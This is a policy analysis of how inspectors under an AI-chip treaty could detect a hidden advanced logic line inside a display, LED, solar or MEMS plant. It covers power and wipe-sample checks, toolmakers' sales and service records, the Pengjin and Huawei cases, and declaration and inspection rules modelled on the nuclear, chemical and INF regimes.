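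Dust is also unusually hard to find in cleanrooms, because filters remove particles all day, staff wipe the surfaces, and sealed boxes separate the wafers from the room air. Exhaust ducts, pump rooms and tools removed for repair would probably hold more residue than a cleanroom wall.

A positive wipe sample can have an innocent cause, even in nuclear inspections. In 2003, IAEA inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium on centrifuge equipment in Iran. Iran said the contamination had arrived on parts bought abroad, and later analysis largely supported that account for many of the particles. Second-hand tools could cause the same problem here, because display, LED and MEMS makers buy used equipment from chip fabs. An etching machine that once worked on advanced logic could bring hafnium with it, so an inspector would want the tool's history before drawing a conclusion.

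### How many honest plants would raise an alarm

Hidden lines would be rare, so even a good test would mostly flag honest plants. Suppose a treaty body monitors 1,000 display, LED, solar and MEMS factories, one of which hides a logic line. Each year, a check of electricity records has a 90 percent chance of catching that factory and wrongly flags 5 percent of the honest ones. The body would then get about 50 false alarms a year and at most one real one.

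If two checks fail for different reasons, requiring both to agree would cut the false alarms to about 2.5 (5 percent of 5 percent of 999) and lower the chance of catching the violator only to 81 percent. But power, water and gas purchases can all raise false alarms for the same reason, because an honest factory that adds a production line uses more of all three. Three alarms from those records might be only slightly stronger evidence than one.

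Combining power records with wipe samples is more informative, because higher television production raises a plant's electricity use but leaves no hafnium in its exhaust ducts. Utility records cost little and cover every plant, so inspectors could use them to choose a few dozen plants to visit, then sample waste and dust there if the treaty allows it.

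## Tool purchases and vendor service records

Premise 4 is that the hidden line's tools arrive unnoticed. A minimal advanced line needs perhaps 100 to 300 tools, and a few companies in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan make most of the specialised ones. A state could edit its own grid data, but not these companies' sales and service records. The records are most useful when a plant has bought a tool that its declared product doesn't need.

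### Tools that would look out of place

An inspector would look mainly for scanners, ion implanters, and tools for overlay metrology, atomic-layer deposition (ALD) and silicon epitaxy. ALD makes the insulator under a transistor's gate, and silicon epitaxy grows the source and drain.

In the table, "normal" means plants of that kind commonly own the tool, "unusual" means a few have a good reason to own it, and "none" means the declared product has no use for it. The entries are judgements, and the company counts outside lithography are approximate.

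| Host plant | EUV scanner | Immersion DUV scanner | ALD | Silicon epitaxy | Ion implanter | Nanometre-scale overlay metrology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display on glass | none | none | unusual | none | normal | none |
| Microdisplay | none | none | normal | none | none | unusual |
| LED | none | none | unusual | none | unusual | none |
| Radio and laser | none | none | normal | none | normal | unusual |
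| Silicon carbide power | none | none | unusual | none | normal | unusual |
| GaN on silicon | none | none | normal | unusual | normal | unusual |
| Solar cell | none | none | normal | none | unusual | none |
| MEMS only | none | none | normal | normal | normal | unusual |
| Image sensor with its own logic | none | normal | normal | normal | normal | normal |
| Companies making the tool | 1 | 2, plus a Chinese newcomer | about 10 | about 5 | about 6 | about 5 |

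Scanners are the best evidence and come from the fewest companies. Nikon competes with ASML in immersion scanners but sells few. *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026), an American Enterprise Institute report, puts ASML's share of immersion shipments at 90 percent, while the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* gives 98.7 percent.

Implanters and ALD tools are weaker evidence because most of these plants have a reason to own them, but the details can still matter. Makers of phone screens use implanters built for sheets of glass, so one built for 300-millimetre wafers would be odd in a display plant. Solar plants use ALD to deposit aluminium oxide, so they have no reason to order hafnium compounds. If an LED plant bought a wafer implanter, a silicon epitaxy tool and nanometre-scale overlay metrology within a year or two, that would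 be much stronger evidence than the implanter alone.

Five companies make 80 to 85 percent of the world's chipmaking equipment, according to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the US House Select Committee on the CCP. They are ASML, the American companies Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research, and Japan's Tokyo Electron. Inspectors with access to these companies' order books would see orders for most of the tools on the market.

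### The records that a tool leaves

| Record | What an inspector can learn | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Model, price, buyer, delivery address | Toolmaker, buyer, banks |
| Export licence | Declared user and purpose | Exporting government |
| Shipping | Weight, route, date | Freight company, customs |
| Installation | Exact site, state of the building | Toolmaker's engineers |
| Spare parts | How heavily the tool runs | Toolmaker, parts suppliers |
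| Consumables | What kind of process it runs | Chemical and gas suppliers |
| Software updates | Which features the owner has | Toolmaker |
| Remote diagnostics | Whether the tool is running | Toolmaker, its local service office |

An order can look suspicious because of its price alone. WinFuture's *Großeinkauf* (2026) reports estimates by the Centre for Technology & Statecraft that Chinese companies bought about 179 NXT:1980i immersion scanners in 2024 and 2025 for more than €11.6 billion, or roughly €65 million each. The microdisplay maker SeeYA had sales of about €36 million in 2024, so one scanner would have cost it almost two years of sales at that level.

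Shipping records help mainly with the largest machines. An EUV scanner weighs about 180 tonnes and travels in large cargo planes (Liu 2026, *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality*). Most etching and deposition tools are much smaller, and one more truckload would not stand out at a busy display plant.

Service records continue for as long as the tool runs, so they can reveal a tool that the state bought years before it signed a treaty. Fedasiuk and Torres report that immersion scanners need specialised maintenance about every six months, and that ASML often does it on site in China. A scanner that ran for five years would need this maintenance about ten times.

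Remote diagnostic data could be the most continuous record of a tool's use, if inspectors could get it. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024), in *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, write that all advanced fab equipment sends some information back to the manufacturer and its local service teams, but that Chinese national security law forbids American companies to share this data with foreign parties. Staff in a toolmaker's Shanghai office might therefore know that a scanner was running in a television factory and be unable to tell an inspector.

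In 2026, ASML used its own records to dispute a US suspicion that one of its EUV machines could be operating in China. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had raised the suspicion with the company, according to Gore-Langton (2026), in *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*. *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China* (TechSpot, 2026) describes the inventory that ASML drew up for officials, which listed 314 EUV machines in use and 26 retired, none of them in China. The company also said that it automatically detects when a machine loses its connection and that customers can't move a machine without its help.

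US officials were not persuaded and said anonymously that ASML had exported EUV-related equipment to China. ASML denies this too, and the officials published no evidence. In December ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said again that the company knows where every EUV machine is and how it is running, according to 凤凰网's *ASML CEO富凯：我们注重商业信誉！彻查全球314台EUV光刻机后无一台在中国大陆* (2026).

ASML's account is credible because so few customers own EUV machines that inspectors could visit them to check the count. It is weakest for the 26 retired machines. ASML can notice when a working machine goes offline, but retired machines are already disconnected, and their parts are easier to move than whole machines.

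### Export rules in 2026

Governments already hold some of these records because of export controls on China. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, the US Commerce Department restricts the sale to anywhere in China of more than three dozen kinds of tool that are useful only for advanced chips. It restricts tools that suit both older and advanced chips only when the buyer makes advanced chips or is on a restricted list. The main one is the Entity List, and American exporters need a licence to sell to companies on it.

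American citizens and companies also need a licence to support advanced fabs in China, which includes servicing tools already there. In September 2025 the department extended the Entity List to any company at least half owned by a listed company. It suspended this rule for a year in November 2025 during a trade truce with China, so the rule did not apply for most of 2026.

The Netherlands blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China in 2019 and has allowed none since. The Dutch government has required licences for the NXT:2000i and newer immersion scanners since September 2023 and for the NXT:1980i since September 2024, though it can still approve individual sales. Japan has required licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment since July 2023. Both countries restrict some sales to particular users, but the House Select Committee on the CCP reports that no ally has matched the American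 limits on tools and services for companies on US trade restriction lists. ASML still services immersion scanners in China.

The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, would give the Netherlands, Japan and other suppliers 150 days to match American restrictions, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). If they refused, Washington could extend its own rules to foreign machines that contain American technology. ASML would then have to stop providing maintenance, software updates and spare parts in China. The Dutch government opposes the bill, which had not become law by early December. Under decrees from 2026, China can heavily penalise a foreign company for dropping a contract because of another country's sanctions, so a toolmaker that complied with those sanctions could break Chinese law.

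A ban on servicing scanners in China would support export controls by making the machines wear out sooner, but it would hinder treaty inspection by removing foreign engineers and data connections from the plants. Patel and colleagues favour much tighter controls, yet they list the loss of this data among the drawbacks. A treaty body would probably want servicing to continue, with toolmakers required to report what they see.

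Export control records also have large gaps. The controls mostly concern China and apply when a tool crosses a border. A Japanese toolmaker that sells an epitaxy tool to a display plant in Japan needs no export licence, so a toolmaking country that broke a treaty would leave fewer official records than China does.

### Pengjin and PXW

The best public example of a possible host plant is Pengjin High-Tech, a GaN startup in Shenzhen. Patel and colleagues reported in October 2024 that it was building a cleanroom across the street from PXW, a maker of advanced logic chips with close links to Huawei. PXW has been on the Entity List since December 2022. Pengjin was not on the list, so it could import nearly any Western tool, including those critical for 7-nanometre chips, except the few that the rules keep out of all of China, such as EUV scanners.

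Patel and colleagues infer that Pengjin would share its tools with PXW. They support this partly with a case at SMIC, where an automated overhead track, called a wafer bridge, connects two fabs. One fab makes advanced logic and is on the Entity List, while the other officially makes older chips and can import tools freely. Wafers could cross the bridge for a few steps on the unrestricted tools and then return. They also point to a new plant next door to SMIC that belongs to Pensun, which is not on the list.

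The inference is reasonable, but nobody has shown publicly that it is true of Pengjin. Patel and colleagues publish satellite pictures and an incomplete chart of how the companies are related. They do not list what Pengjin bought, describe a wafer bridge between its building and PXW's, report that any tool was moved across the street, or show that Pengjin's GaN business was a pretence.

Location alone is moderate evidence, because honest chip companies also cluster together to share suppliers and staff. If a GaN startup serving as a front would be next to a listed fab 80 percent of the time, and an honest one 10 percent of the time, then being next to one would raise the odds that a startup is a front from 1:50 to 8:50, or about 1:6. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why an inspector would want to see Pengjin's order book. A GaN plant has a use for implanters and ALD tools,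 but an immersion scanner or nanometre-scale overlay metrology would be much harder to explain.

Pengjin also differs from a host plant because it could have helped to supply PXW's logic line but could not have hidden it, since the line was already public knowledge. The case therefore bears on premise 4 more than on the others. An honest-looking purchase by a GaN company would satisfy the export authorities, and moving the tool across a street would leave no customs record. If the toolmaker's engineers still visited, they would notice on their next visit that the tool was gone.

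Soon afterwards, in December 2024, the US government restricted three other companies around Huawei, the memory maker SwaySure and the fabs SiEn and Pengxinxu. In October 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP named PXW but not Pengjin among its examples of restricted Chinese chip companies, a list it did not present as complete. It also reported that a Shenzhen city government investment company owns PXW, SwaySure, Pengxinxu and the toolmaker SiCarrier. Even when in force, the US ownership rule would not extend restrictions from one company to another that shares its unlisted owner, because neither owns the other.

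### Huawei's network of fabs

Pengjin was a small part of what outsiders describe as an effort by Huawei to make its own chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association warned in 2023 that Huawei had bought at least two plants and was building three more, according to Evertiq's *Huawei's building a secret chip manufacturing network*. The association estimated state support at $30 billion.

OODA Loop's *Satellite images reveal Huawei's advanced chip production line in China* summarises a 2025 Financial Times report that included satellite pictures of three sites in Guanlan, a district of Shenzhen. Construction began at all three sites in 2022, in the same distinctive style. People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that Huawei operates one of them and would make 7-nanometre processors there.

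By 2026 the Chinese government was less secretive about Huawei's chip work. According to The Next Web's *Beijing put Huawei's secret chip lab on national TV* (2026), state television showed a Huawei chip laboratory in Shanghai for the first time in May, without explaining what it develops. Huawei's target for the year was 1.6 million dies for its Ascend AI processors, so it was hiding its suppliers and partners more than its products. The network is evidence of how a state evades export controls, but a state evading a treaty would have more reason to hide the chips themselves.

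Being identified did not stop the network from buying foreign equipment. Outsiders identified it within about a year of the start of construction in Guanlan, yet Patel and colleagues estimate that it spent $7.3 billion on foreign equipment in 2024, the year after the public warning. That made it the fourth-largest buyer in the world.

A single hidden line would be much harder to spot in totals like these, so inspectors would need records of individual tools. If the line used 100 to 300 tools costing $10 million each on average (a guess), it would cost $1 billion to $3 billion. That is 3 to 8 percent of the $38 billion that Chinese customers spent with the five largest toolmakers in 2024.

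### Stockpiles, used tools and resale

The strongest objection to relying on purchase records is that China has already bought the scanners. It has received about 343 immersion scanners since 2012, including 270 of the NXT:1980i, according to Centre for Technology & Statecraft figures reported by WinFuture. More than half of the total arrived in 2024 and 2025. Nobody outside China knows how many still run.

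A hidden line would need very few scanners. Fedasiuk and Torres calculate that one NXT:1980i can make at most about 2.4 million wafer passes a year. A line that starts 280 wafers a month, with 100 exposures each, needs 336,000 passes a year, or 14 percent of one scanner's capacity. A line that starts 1,400 wafers a month needs 70 percent. Even if inspectors could confirm the location of each of the 343 scanners with 99 percent certainty, they would expect to be unsure about three or four, which is more than the line requires.

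China's stockpile of scanners makes new orders there a poor warning sign, but it affects the usefulness of service records much less because old scanners need maintenance too. A treaty body would first have to inventory existing scanners using ASML's delivery and service records. This would be easier in a country with ten scanners than in one with 343.

Used tools cause a similar problem. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reports that international banks regularly auction older chipmaking equipment, and that auctions in China sold old ASML lithography machines as recently as October 2025. Buyers sometimes use networks of intermediary companies to hide who is paying. The second-hand market probably makes purchase records far less useful for tracking etching, deposition and implant tools. Records for immersion scanners remain more useful, because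 ASML knows the first owner of each machine and inspectors can ask that owner where it went.

A company can also resell a tool within its own country without an export licence or a customs form. Patel and colleagues note that a supplier can deliver a tool to a warehouse, and the owner can then move it into any fab. The House Select Committee on the CCP recommends that exporters sell only to final users and fit tools with location tracking. Tracking would help, though the owner physically controls the tool and has a strong reason to disable the tracker. If the tracker stopped transmitting, inspectors would at least have a reason to visit.

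Independent service companies weaken vendor service records most, because they can replace the toolmaker's engineers. Chinese fabs have been using third-party engineers and grey-market parts to keep older ASML machines running, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. A scanner that ASML has not serviced for two years might be scrap or running in another building. Inspectors should therefore investigate gaps in service, though many will have innocent explanations.

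### Chinese-made tools

Tools made in China leave no foreign sales record. They made up 35 percent of Chinese fabs' equipment purchases in 2025, up from about 10 percent three years earlier, Tom's Hardware reports. The share was above 40 percent for etching and thin-film deposition, 25 percent for metrology and 18 percent for lithography, and most of the lithography machines were for older chips or packaging. Since the end of 2025, Chinese fabs have had to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from domestic suppliers.

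Foreign sales records already omit much of what a Chinese plant could install for most steps in a logic line, with scanners the main exception. Chinese toolmakers keep records too, but a treaty body would have to get them from companies that answer to the state under inspection.

That exception is weakening. *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (Potkin) reports that a state-owned company called Aishengna began producing immersion scanners in Shanghai in July 2026. Aishengna planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027 for leading chipmakers including SMIC. The machines need more testing and are far from matching ASML's. Aishengna has 7 billion yuan of registered capital but no website, which suggests its records would be of little help to an outsider.

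Forecasts for these machines differ widely. The AI Futures Project compares China's progress with ASML's history and expects Chinese scanners to make 7-nanometre chips at commercial scale in the mid-2030s. Analysts at the bank UBS expect Chinese immersion scanners in high-volume manufacturing within two to five years, according to The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*. The two forecasts are not directly comparable, because a scanner can be in volume use for older chips long before it is good enough for 7 nanometres.

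A violator could also manage with a worse scanner than a commercial fab would need. At 280 wafers a month and 100 exposures each, a scanner that printed only 50 wafers an hour, about a sixth of the speed of ASML's, would finish in 560 of the roughly 720 hours in a month. The obstacle is alignment rather than speed, because repeated exposures must line up to within a few nanometres, and Aishengna has published no alignment figure. Once such a machine works well enough, ASML's records will no longer show whether a Chinese plant has an immersion scanner.

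Some foreign records would remain for a few years. Tom's Hardware reports that many critical parts of the Chinese scanners come from Japan, and that delays there have limited production in 2026. Chinese companies also make less than 1 percent of the light-sensitive coatings that the country's DUV machines use, according to the AI Futures Project. But a small line would need little coating. At roughly two millilitres per layer, 280 wafers a month with 80 layers each would use about 45 litres, which an intermediary could easily add to a legitimate fab's order.

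### The EUV prototype in Shenzhen

Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team of former ASML engineers had completed a prototype EUV machine in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen early that year. The machine produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. The team used parts from older ASML machines and from ASML's suppliers, bought on second-hand markets, as well as export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon. The Chinese government wants the machine to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

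Progress on China's prototype EUV machine seems slow. Tom's Hardware reported in August 2026 that it had still not exposed a wafer. Chinese research groups are also working on better light sources. One at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts of EUV light, compared with about 600 in ASML's production machines. The AI Futures Project expects commercial use of Chinese EUV machines in the late 2030s at the earliest.

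A small line might not need a scanner with commercial performance either. An EUV scanner with a sixth of the light would print at roughly a sixth of the speed, or about 37 wafers an hour instead of 220. Printing 20 EUV layers on each of 280 wafers a month would take about 150 hours. The prototype's optics are the bigger problem, because the team has struggled to match those that the German company Zeiss makes for ASML.

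For now, the prototype does little to weaken the case for watching EUV scanners, because it can't make chips and is far larger than ASML's bus-sized machines. Reuters' sources said it fills nearly an entire factory floor. A large display plant could have room for it, but most LED and MEMS plants could not.

The project's secrecy is more worrying for inspectors than its technology. Recruits worked under false names, and no outsider could know what they were building. The purchases of restricted parts did not expose the project publicly, and the prototype had been complete for most of a year before Reuters described it. Reuters learned of it from people who knew the project.

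## Declaration and inspection rules for neighbouring industries

Premise 5 is that no inspector has both a right and a reason to enter the host plant. Purchase records or electricity data can give inspectors a reason, but only a treaty can give them the right. If a chip treaty covered only chipmakers, inspectors could enter a display or LED plant only after formally raising a suspicion about it. Negotiators would therefore have to decide whether the treaty should also cover factories that make no logic chips.

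### What the proposals cover

Published proposals focus on companies that openly make chips. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for AI agreements. Six would track chip production, three would send inspectors into chip plants and two would control exports of chipmaking equipment, but the comparison has no category for factories in other industries. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests working with the few companies that make cutting-edge chips, such as TSMC, Intel, SMIC and Samsung.

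Some of the suggested methods would also work badly in other industries. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* proposes that inspectors use a plant's floor area or number of lithography machines to set an upper limit on its chip output. Both measures would give a large LCD plant a very high limit, even though it makes no chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* suggests tracking specialised equipment and materials, such as EUV machines, to identify every relevant fab, but EUV records alone would miss a DUV line. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* has a framework for undeclared activity, but it targets hidden data centres and scattered collections of AI chips.

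Baker suggests three ways to find undeclared fabs: satellites and other national intelligence, suppliers' sales records, and challenge inspections, which a state can request at a site it suspects. Satellites are less useful when a company fits out an existing building, because there is much less construction to see.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues comes closest to covering neighbouring industries. It would monitor plants "producing or potentially producing" AI chips, but the annex that is meant to define these plants does not exist yet. A broad definition could include an image-sensor fab or even a large empty cleanroom. The draft also covers chip packaging, so TSMC's packaging plant in the old Innolux factory would probably already be included. Inspectors would oversee a monitored chip plant's switch to another product, but the draft has no matching rule for a display or solar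 plant that switches to chips.

Many of the display plants are in Taiwan, which could not easily sign such a treaty. The IAEA inspects Taiwan's nuclear sites under an agreement with Taiwan and the United States, and Scher and colleagues suggest something similar for chips. The chip agreement would have to cover the display makers AUO and Innolux as well as TSMC.

The draft allows challenge inspections of sites that are not on the list. A state would have to open the site within 24 hours, and no state would receive more than 20 inspections a year. But the treaty's executive council, whose first members would be the United States and China, would have to approve each inspection by consensus. Either country could therefore block an inspection on its own territory.

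### Chemical plants that make nothing forbidden

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, deals with a similar problem, because the reactors, pipes and skilled staff at a pesticide or plastics factory could also make nerve agents. The convention sorts the most worrying chemicals into three lists, called schedules, and has rules for sites that make or use them. A fourth category, "other chemical production facilities", covers sites whose products are on none of the lists.

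A state must declare such a site if it synthesised more than 200 tonnes of ordinary organic chemicals in the previous year. The threshold is only 30 tonnes for a single chemical that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, because nerve agents and mustard gas contain these elements. Sites that make only explosives or hydrocarbons are exempt. The declaration gives little more than the site's name, location, main activities and rough number of plants.

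The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) chooses which of these sites to visit partly at random, with weights for geography, the site's characteristics and proposals from member states. Inspectors give five days' notice and usually stay for a day. They tour the site, agree on an inspection plan, then examine the plant and its records. No site receives more than two visits a year. A country receives at most three visits plus 5 percent of its declared sites, or 20 visits, whichever is lower. This limit also covers sites that handle Schedule 3 chemicals. A country with 1,000 declared sites would otherwise get up to 53 visits, so the limit of 20 applies.

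About 4,000 of these sites worldwide are large enough for inspection, and the OPCW visits roughly 170 a year, so each site can expect a visit about once every 24 years on average. The OPCW has never announced that a routine visit to one of them uncovered weapons production. This is weak evidence that nobody cheated, because a site has only about a 4 percent chance of being visited in a given year.

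The best-known violations came to light in other ways. By investigating attacks in Syria, the OPCW established that the country had used chemical weapons after joining the convention in 2013. The convention also lets any member request a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but no member did so in the convention's first 25 years. A challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the OPCW's 41-member council vote within 12 hours to stop it, so the accused state cannot block it alone. This rule is much stronger than the one in the draft AI treaty.

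### Nuclear equipment makers and neighbouring buildings

The IAEA learned in Iraq that inspecting only declared activities is dangerous. Before the 1991 Gulf War, its inspectors regularly checked the declared reactor fuel at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, while Iraqi scientists worked on uranium enrichment in other buildings on the same site. Baker reports that Iraq's near success led governments to strengthen the inspection system considerably.

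The main result was the Additional Protocol of 1997, which a state accepts on top of its ordinary safeguards agreement. The state must describe every building on its nuclear sites, including those with no nuclear material. It must also declare factories that make certain specialised equipment, such as rotor tubes for uranium-enrichment centrifuges, and report exports of listed equipment. The IAEA can request access at 24 hours' notice, or at two hours' notice for a building on a site where its inspectors are already working.

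This access is for resolving doubts, not for regular visits. Baker quotes the protocol's rule that the IAEA "shall not mechanistically or systematically" verify the extra information. If a state cannot grant access to an equipment factory, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency in some other way.

The nuclear case most like a host plant is Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran that passed as a watch factory. The IAEA asked to visit it in early 2003, but Iran did not allow samples until August, after it had substantially rebuilt the interior. Inspectors still found particles of enriched uranium, and Iran admitted in October that it had tested centrifuges there. Iran had no Additional Protocol in force, so the IAEA had little power to get access sooner.

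More than 140 states now have an Additional Protocol in force. Baker finds no known major failure of the IAEA's system in states that accept one. That record partly reflects which states signed, since nearly all known secret programmes were in states without a protocol. Iran applied its protocol for some years and stopped in 2021. A chip treaty could have the same weakness if its rules for neighbouring industries were optional.

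A chip treaty modelled on the protocol would reach less far into neighbouring industries than one modelled on the chemical rules. The protocol covers buildings beside nuclear plants and makers of specialised equipment, but not every factory with useful machines. The chip equivalent would be a list of buildings beside fabs and of toolmakers. It would have included Pengjin, the GaN company across the street from an advanced logic plant, but not a display plant in another city.

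### Inspectors at the gate of a missile plant

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. A Soviet plant at Votkinsk had assembled one of the banned missiles, the SS-20, and went on making the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile with a similar first stage. The treaty allowed the plant to keep operating, so the Americans needed a way to tell which of the two missiles was leaving it.

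American inspectors lived at Votkinsk and watched the factory gate around the clock for 13 years, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. They did not enter the factories, but according to Scher and colleagues, they could weigh any vehicle large enough to carry a relevant missile and, in some cases, X-ray it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes another check, in which inspectors measured neutrons to tell SS-20 missiles from SS-25s. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 one, so the measurement could distinguish them without revealing much else about the design.

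In 1990 the two sides quarrelled over the X-ray machine, and some missiles left Votkinsk without a scan. Still, the parties destroyed more than 2,600 missiles under the treaty. The serious violation came after the gate monitoring had ended, when Russia developed a banned cruise missile at another company. Baker notes that the United States accused Russia about five years after development began.

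Gate monitoring works less well for chips than for missiles because chips are small. A hidden line that starts 280 wafers a month would produce about 11 boxes of wafers a month, few enough to fit in a van. Incoming tools are easier to notice. ASML shipped its first high-NA scanner in more than 250 crates. But display plants also receive huge machines, so such a delivery would stand out less there. Gate monitoring also needs a permanent team at each plant, which a treaty body could afford at a few plants under serious suspicion but not at hundreds.

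### What should trigger a declaration

The chemical rules use production volume as a trigger for requiring a state to declare a site. A display plant's output volume would be a poor indicator of whether it could hold a logic line, so a chip treaty needs a different trigger. The table applies three possible triggers to the hard cases, assuming that owners report honestly. Several entries are estimates because companies often do not publish their cleanroom areas.

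| Plant | At least 2,000 m² of cleanroom | 300 mm wafer handling | Listed tool, such as an immersion or EUV scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large LCD plant | yes | no | no |
| Closed display plant | only if the rule covers idle space | no | no |
| Solar cell plant | depends on the ISO class | no | no |
| MEMS foundry the size of Silex's | yes | no | no |
| SeeYA's microdisplay plant | probably | yes | no |
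| Infineon's Villach site | yes | yes | probably not |
| Pengjin's GaN plant | probably | not known | depends on its purchases |
| Zhonghuan Advanced's chip-wafer plants | probably | yes | no |
| Sensor fab with its own 28 nm logic | yes | yes | yes |

A violator would not report honestly, which would weaken some triggers more than others. The owner of an LCD plant with a secret line would leave out the wafers and the scanner but could hardly deny owning a large cleanroom, which appears in building permits, old press releases and suppliers' records. The cleanroom trigger puts the plant on the list even if its owner lies. The wafer and scanner triggers depend on the owner's honesty or on someone else's records.

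The cleanroom trigger's weakness is that it would catch many innocent plants, including pharmaceutical factories as well as display, LED and sensor plants. A strict air-cleanliness limit would shorten the list, but it could miss a hidden logic line, because sealed wafer boxes and minienvironments let such a line work in a fairly dirty room. Negotiators could exempt drug makers, as the chemical rules exempt refineries, but a violator might then hide a logic line in a drug factory. The rule should also count all the cleanroom space on a site together, so that an owner can't avoid it by dividing the space between buildings.

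A trigger based on 300-millimetre wafers would produce a much shorter list. It would include SeeYA and the chip-wafer plants but miss every plant that works on glass, sapphire or smaller wafers.

Listed tools are the most specific trigger, but this one depends on toolmakers' records, which do not cover every second-hand or Chinese-made machine.

A treaty could set its declaration and inspection rules in tiers, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does with its schedules. Any site with at least 2,000 square metres of cleanroom would file a short form with a floor plan. Sites that handle 300-millimetre wafers would also declare their wafer purchases and main customers. Sites with a listed lithography scanner would accept the same monitoring as chip plants.

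Idle buildings need their own rule because a closed plant has no production to declare. TSMC opened AP8 less than eight months after it agreed to buy the plant, so an annual declaration could be filed after new tools have already arrived. Scher and colleagues propose that states update their registers of AI chip clusters every 90 days. Updating cleanroom registers just as often, and requiring notice whenever a plant closes or changes its product, would give inspectors time to visit before a new line could start production.

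### What a visit would expose

Companies would object to visits to protect their secrets. Harack and colleagues expect strong resistance from leading chipmakers and their governments, since part of those companies' lead depends on trade secrets. Display and LED makers also guard their deposition recipes, and some radio-chip plants make parts for military radar. A government might request a visit for reasons unrelated to the treaty, a danger that Harack and colleagues note for challenge inspections generally.

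An inspector needs to learn less in a neighbouring industry's plant than in a chip fab. In a fab, the inspector may need to find out what the chips can do and whether somebody has tampered with them. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers et al., 2026) concludes that no single technique is enough to establish that chips are sound. In a display plant, the inspector only needs to find out whether there is a logic line, not how the displays are made.

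The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a host protect sensitive information during an inspection through a procedure called managed access. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also ask that sample analysis report only whether listed chemicals are present, or that inspectors choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of seeing them all. Harack and colleagues mention a similar nuclear practice, in which inspectors weigh an object or measure its outside without looking at it directly. In a display plant, an inspector could check a covered machine's footprint and loading port, since a port for glass sheets more than a metre wide does not suit a 300-millimetre wafer.

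Random selection costs some certainty. Suppose a display hall has 40 zones of 800 square metres, and a hidden line fills four of them, or 3,200 square metres. An inspector who chooses ten zones has this chance of entering at least one that belongs to the line:

1 − (30 × 29 × 28 × 27) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 0.70

With 20 zones, the chance rises to about 95 percent. The host can refuse to show half of its hall and still give nearly full assurance, as long as the inspector chooses which parts to see.

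Advance notice of an inspection matters less when inspectors are looking for a chip line than when they are looking for papers or loose chips. An operator could carry away wafers and masks in a day, but not a hundred or more tools, their pipes and a scanner's pedestal. The five days' notice that the OPCW gives would probably do little harm. Half a year, as at Kalaye, would be long enough to strip a small line and rebuild the room.

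Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new verification tools could make AI governance credible without requiring states or companies to expose their secrets. Much of the verification in neighbouring industries needs only older methods, such as covers, floor plans and tape measures.

### The odds of finding one plant in 2,000

Suppose the cleanroom trigger produces a list of 2,000 plants, one of which hides a logic line. If inspectors visit 100 plants at random each year, and they always find the line when they visit that plant, they have a 100 / 2,000 = 5 percent chance of finding it in any given year.

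Random sampling is much better at finding missing chips than at finding a hidden fab. Baker assumes that a violation requires at least 10,000 chips, so detecting any one of them can expose it. A hidden fab is a single site, so inspectors would need to visit 1,800 of the 2,000 plants, without repeats, to have a 90 percent chance of visiting it.

Screening helps more than extra visits. Suppose inspectors use power, purchase and satellite records to cut the list to 200 plants, and the violator stays on the shortlist 80 percent of the time. The yearly chance is then

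0.8 × 100 / 200 = 40 percent

The screen can be useful even if it often misses the violator. A shortlist of 200 is a tenth of the full list, so it beats random choice whenever it includes the violator more than 10 percent of the time. If it included the violator only half the time, the chance of inspecting the violator would still be 25 percent. Half could be a realistic figure for large display plants, whose power use would rise by only about an eighth.

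The table includes the 70 percent chance that a visit to ten zones succeeds. The last two rows show a country with half the plants and the OPCW's limit of 20 visits.

| Method | Plants to choose from | Visits a year | Yearly chance if every visit succeeds | Yearly chance if 70% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2,000 | 100 | 5% | 3.5% |
| Screened | 200 | 100 | 40% | 28% |
| Random, one country | 1,000 | 20 | 2% | 1.4% |
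| Screened, one country | 100 | 20 | 16% | 11% |

The limit on visits per country matters almost as much as the total number of visits. China has most of the world's solar plants and many of its display plants, so a limit of 20 visits per country would concentrate the spare inspections in countries with fewer candidate plants.

A hidden line has to survive for several years, which improves the odds. A yearly chance of 28 percent would add up to 81 percent over five years if the screen started afresh each time. But a plant that escapes the screen once will probably escape it again for the same reason, for example because its power use is too large for the change to show. If the same 20 percent of violators always escaped, the five-year chance would be

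0.8 × (1 − 0.65^5) ≈ 71 percent

where 0.65 is the chance that a shortlisted violator gets through one year. Inspectors could keep ten of the 100 visits for plants outside the shortlist. This would lower the yearly chance of a catch from 28 to about 25 percent, but it would mean that no plant could count on being left alone.

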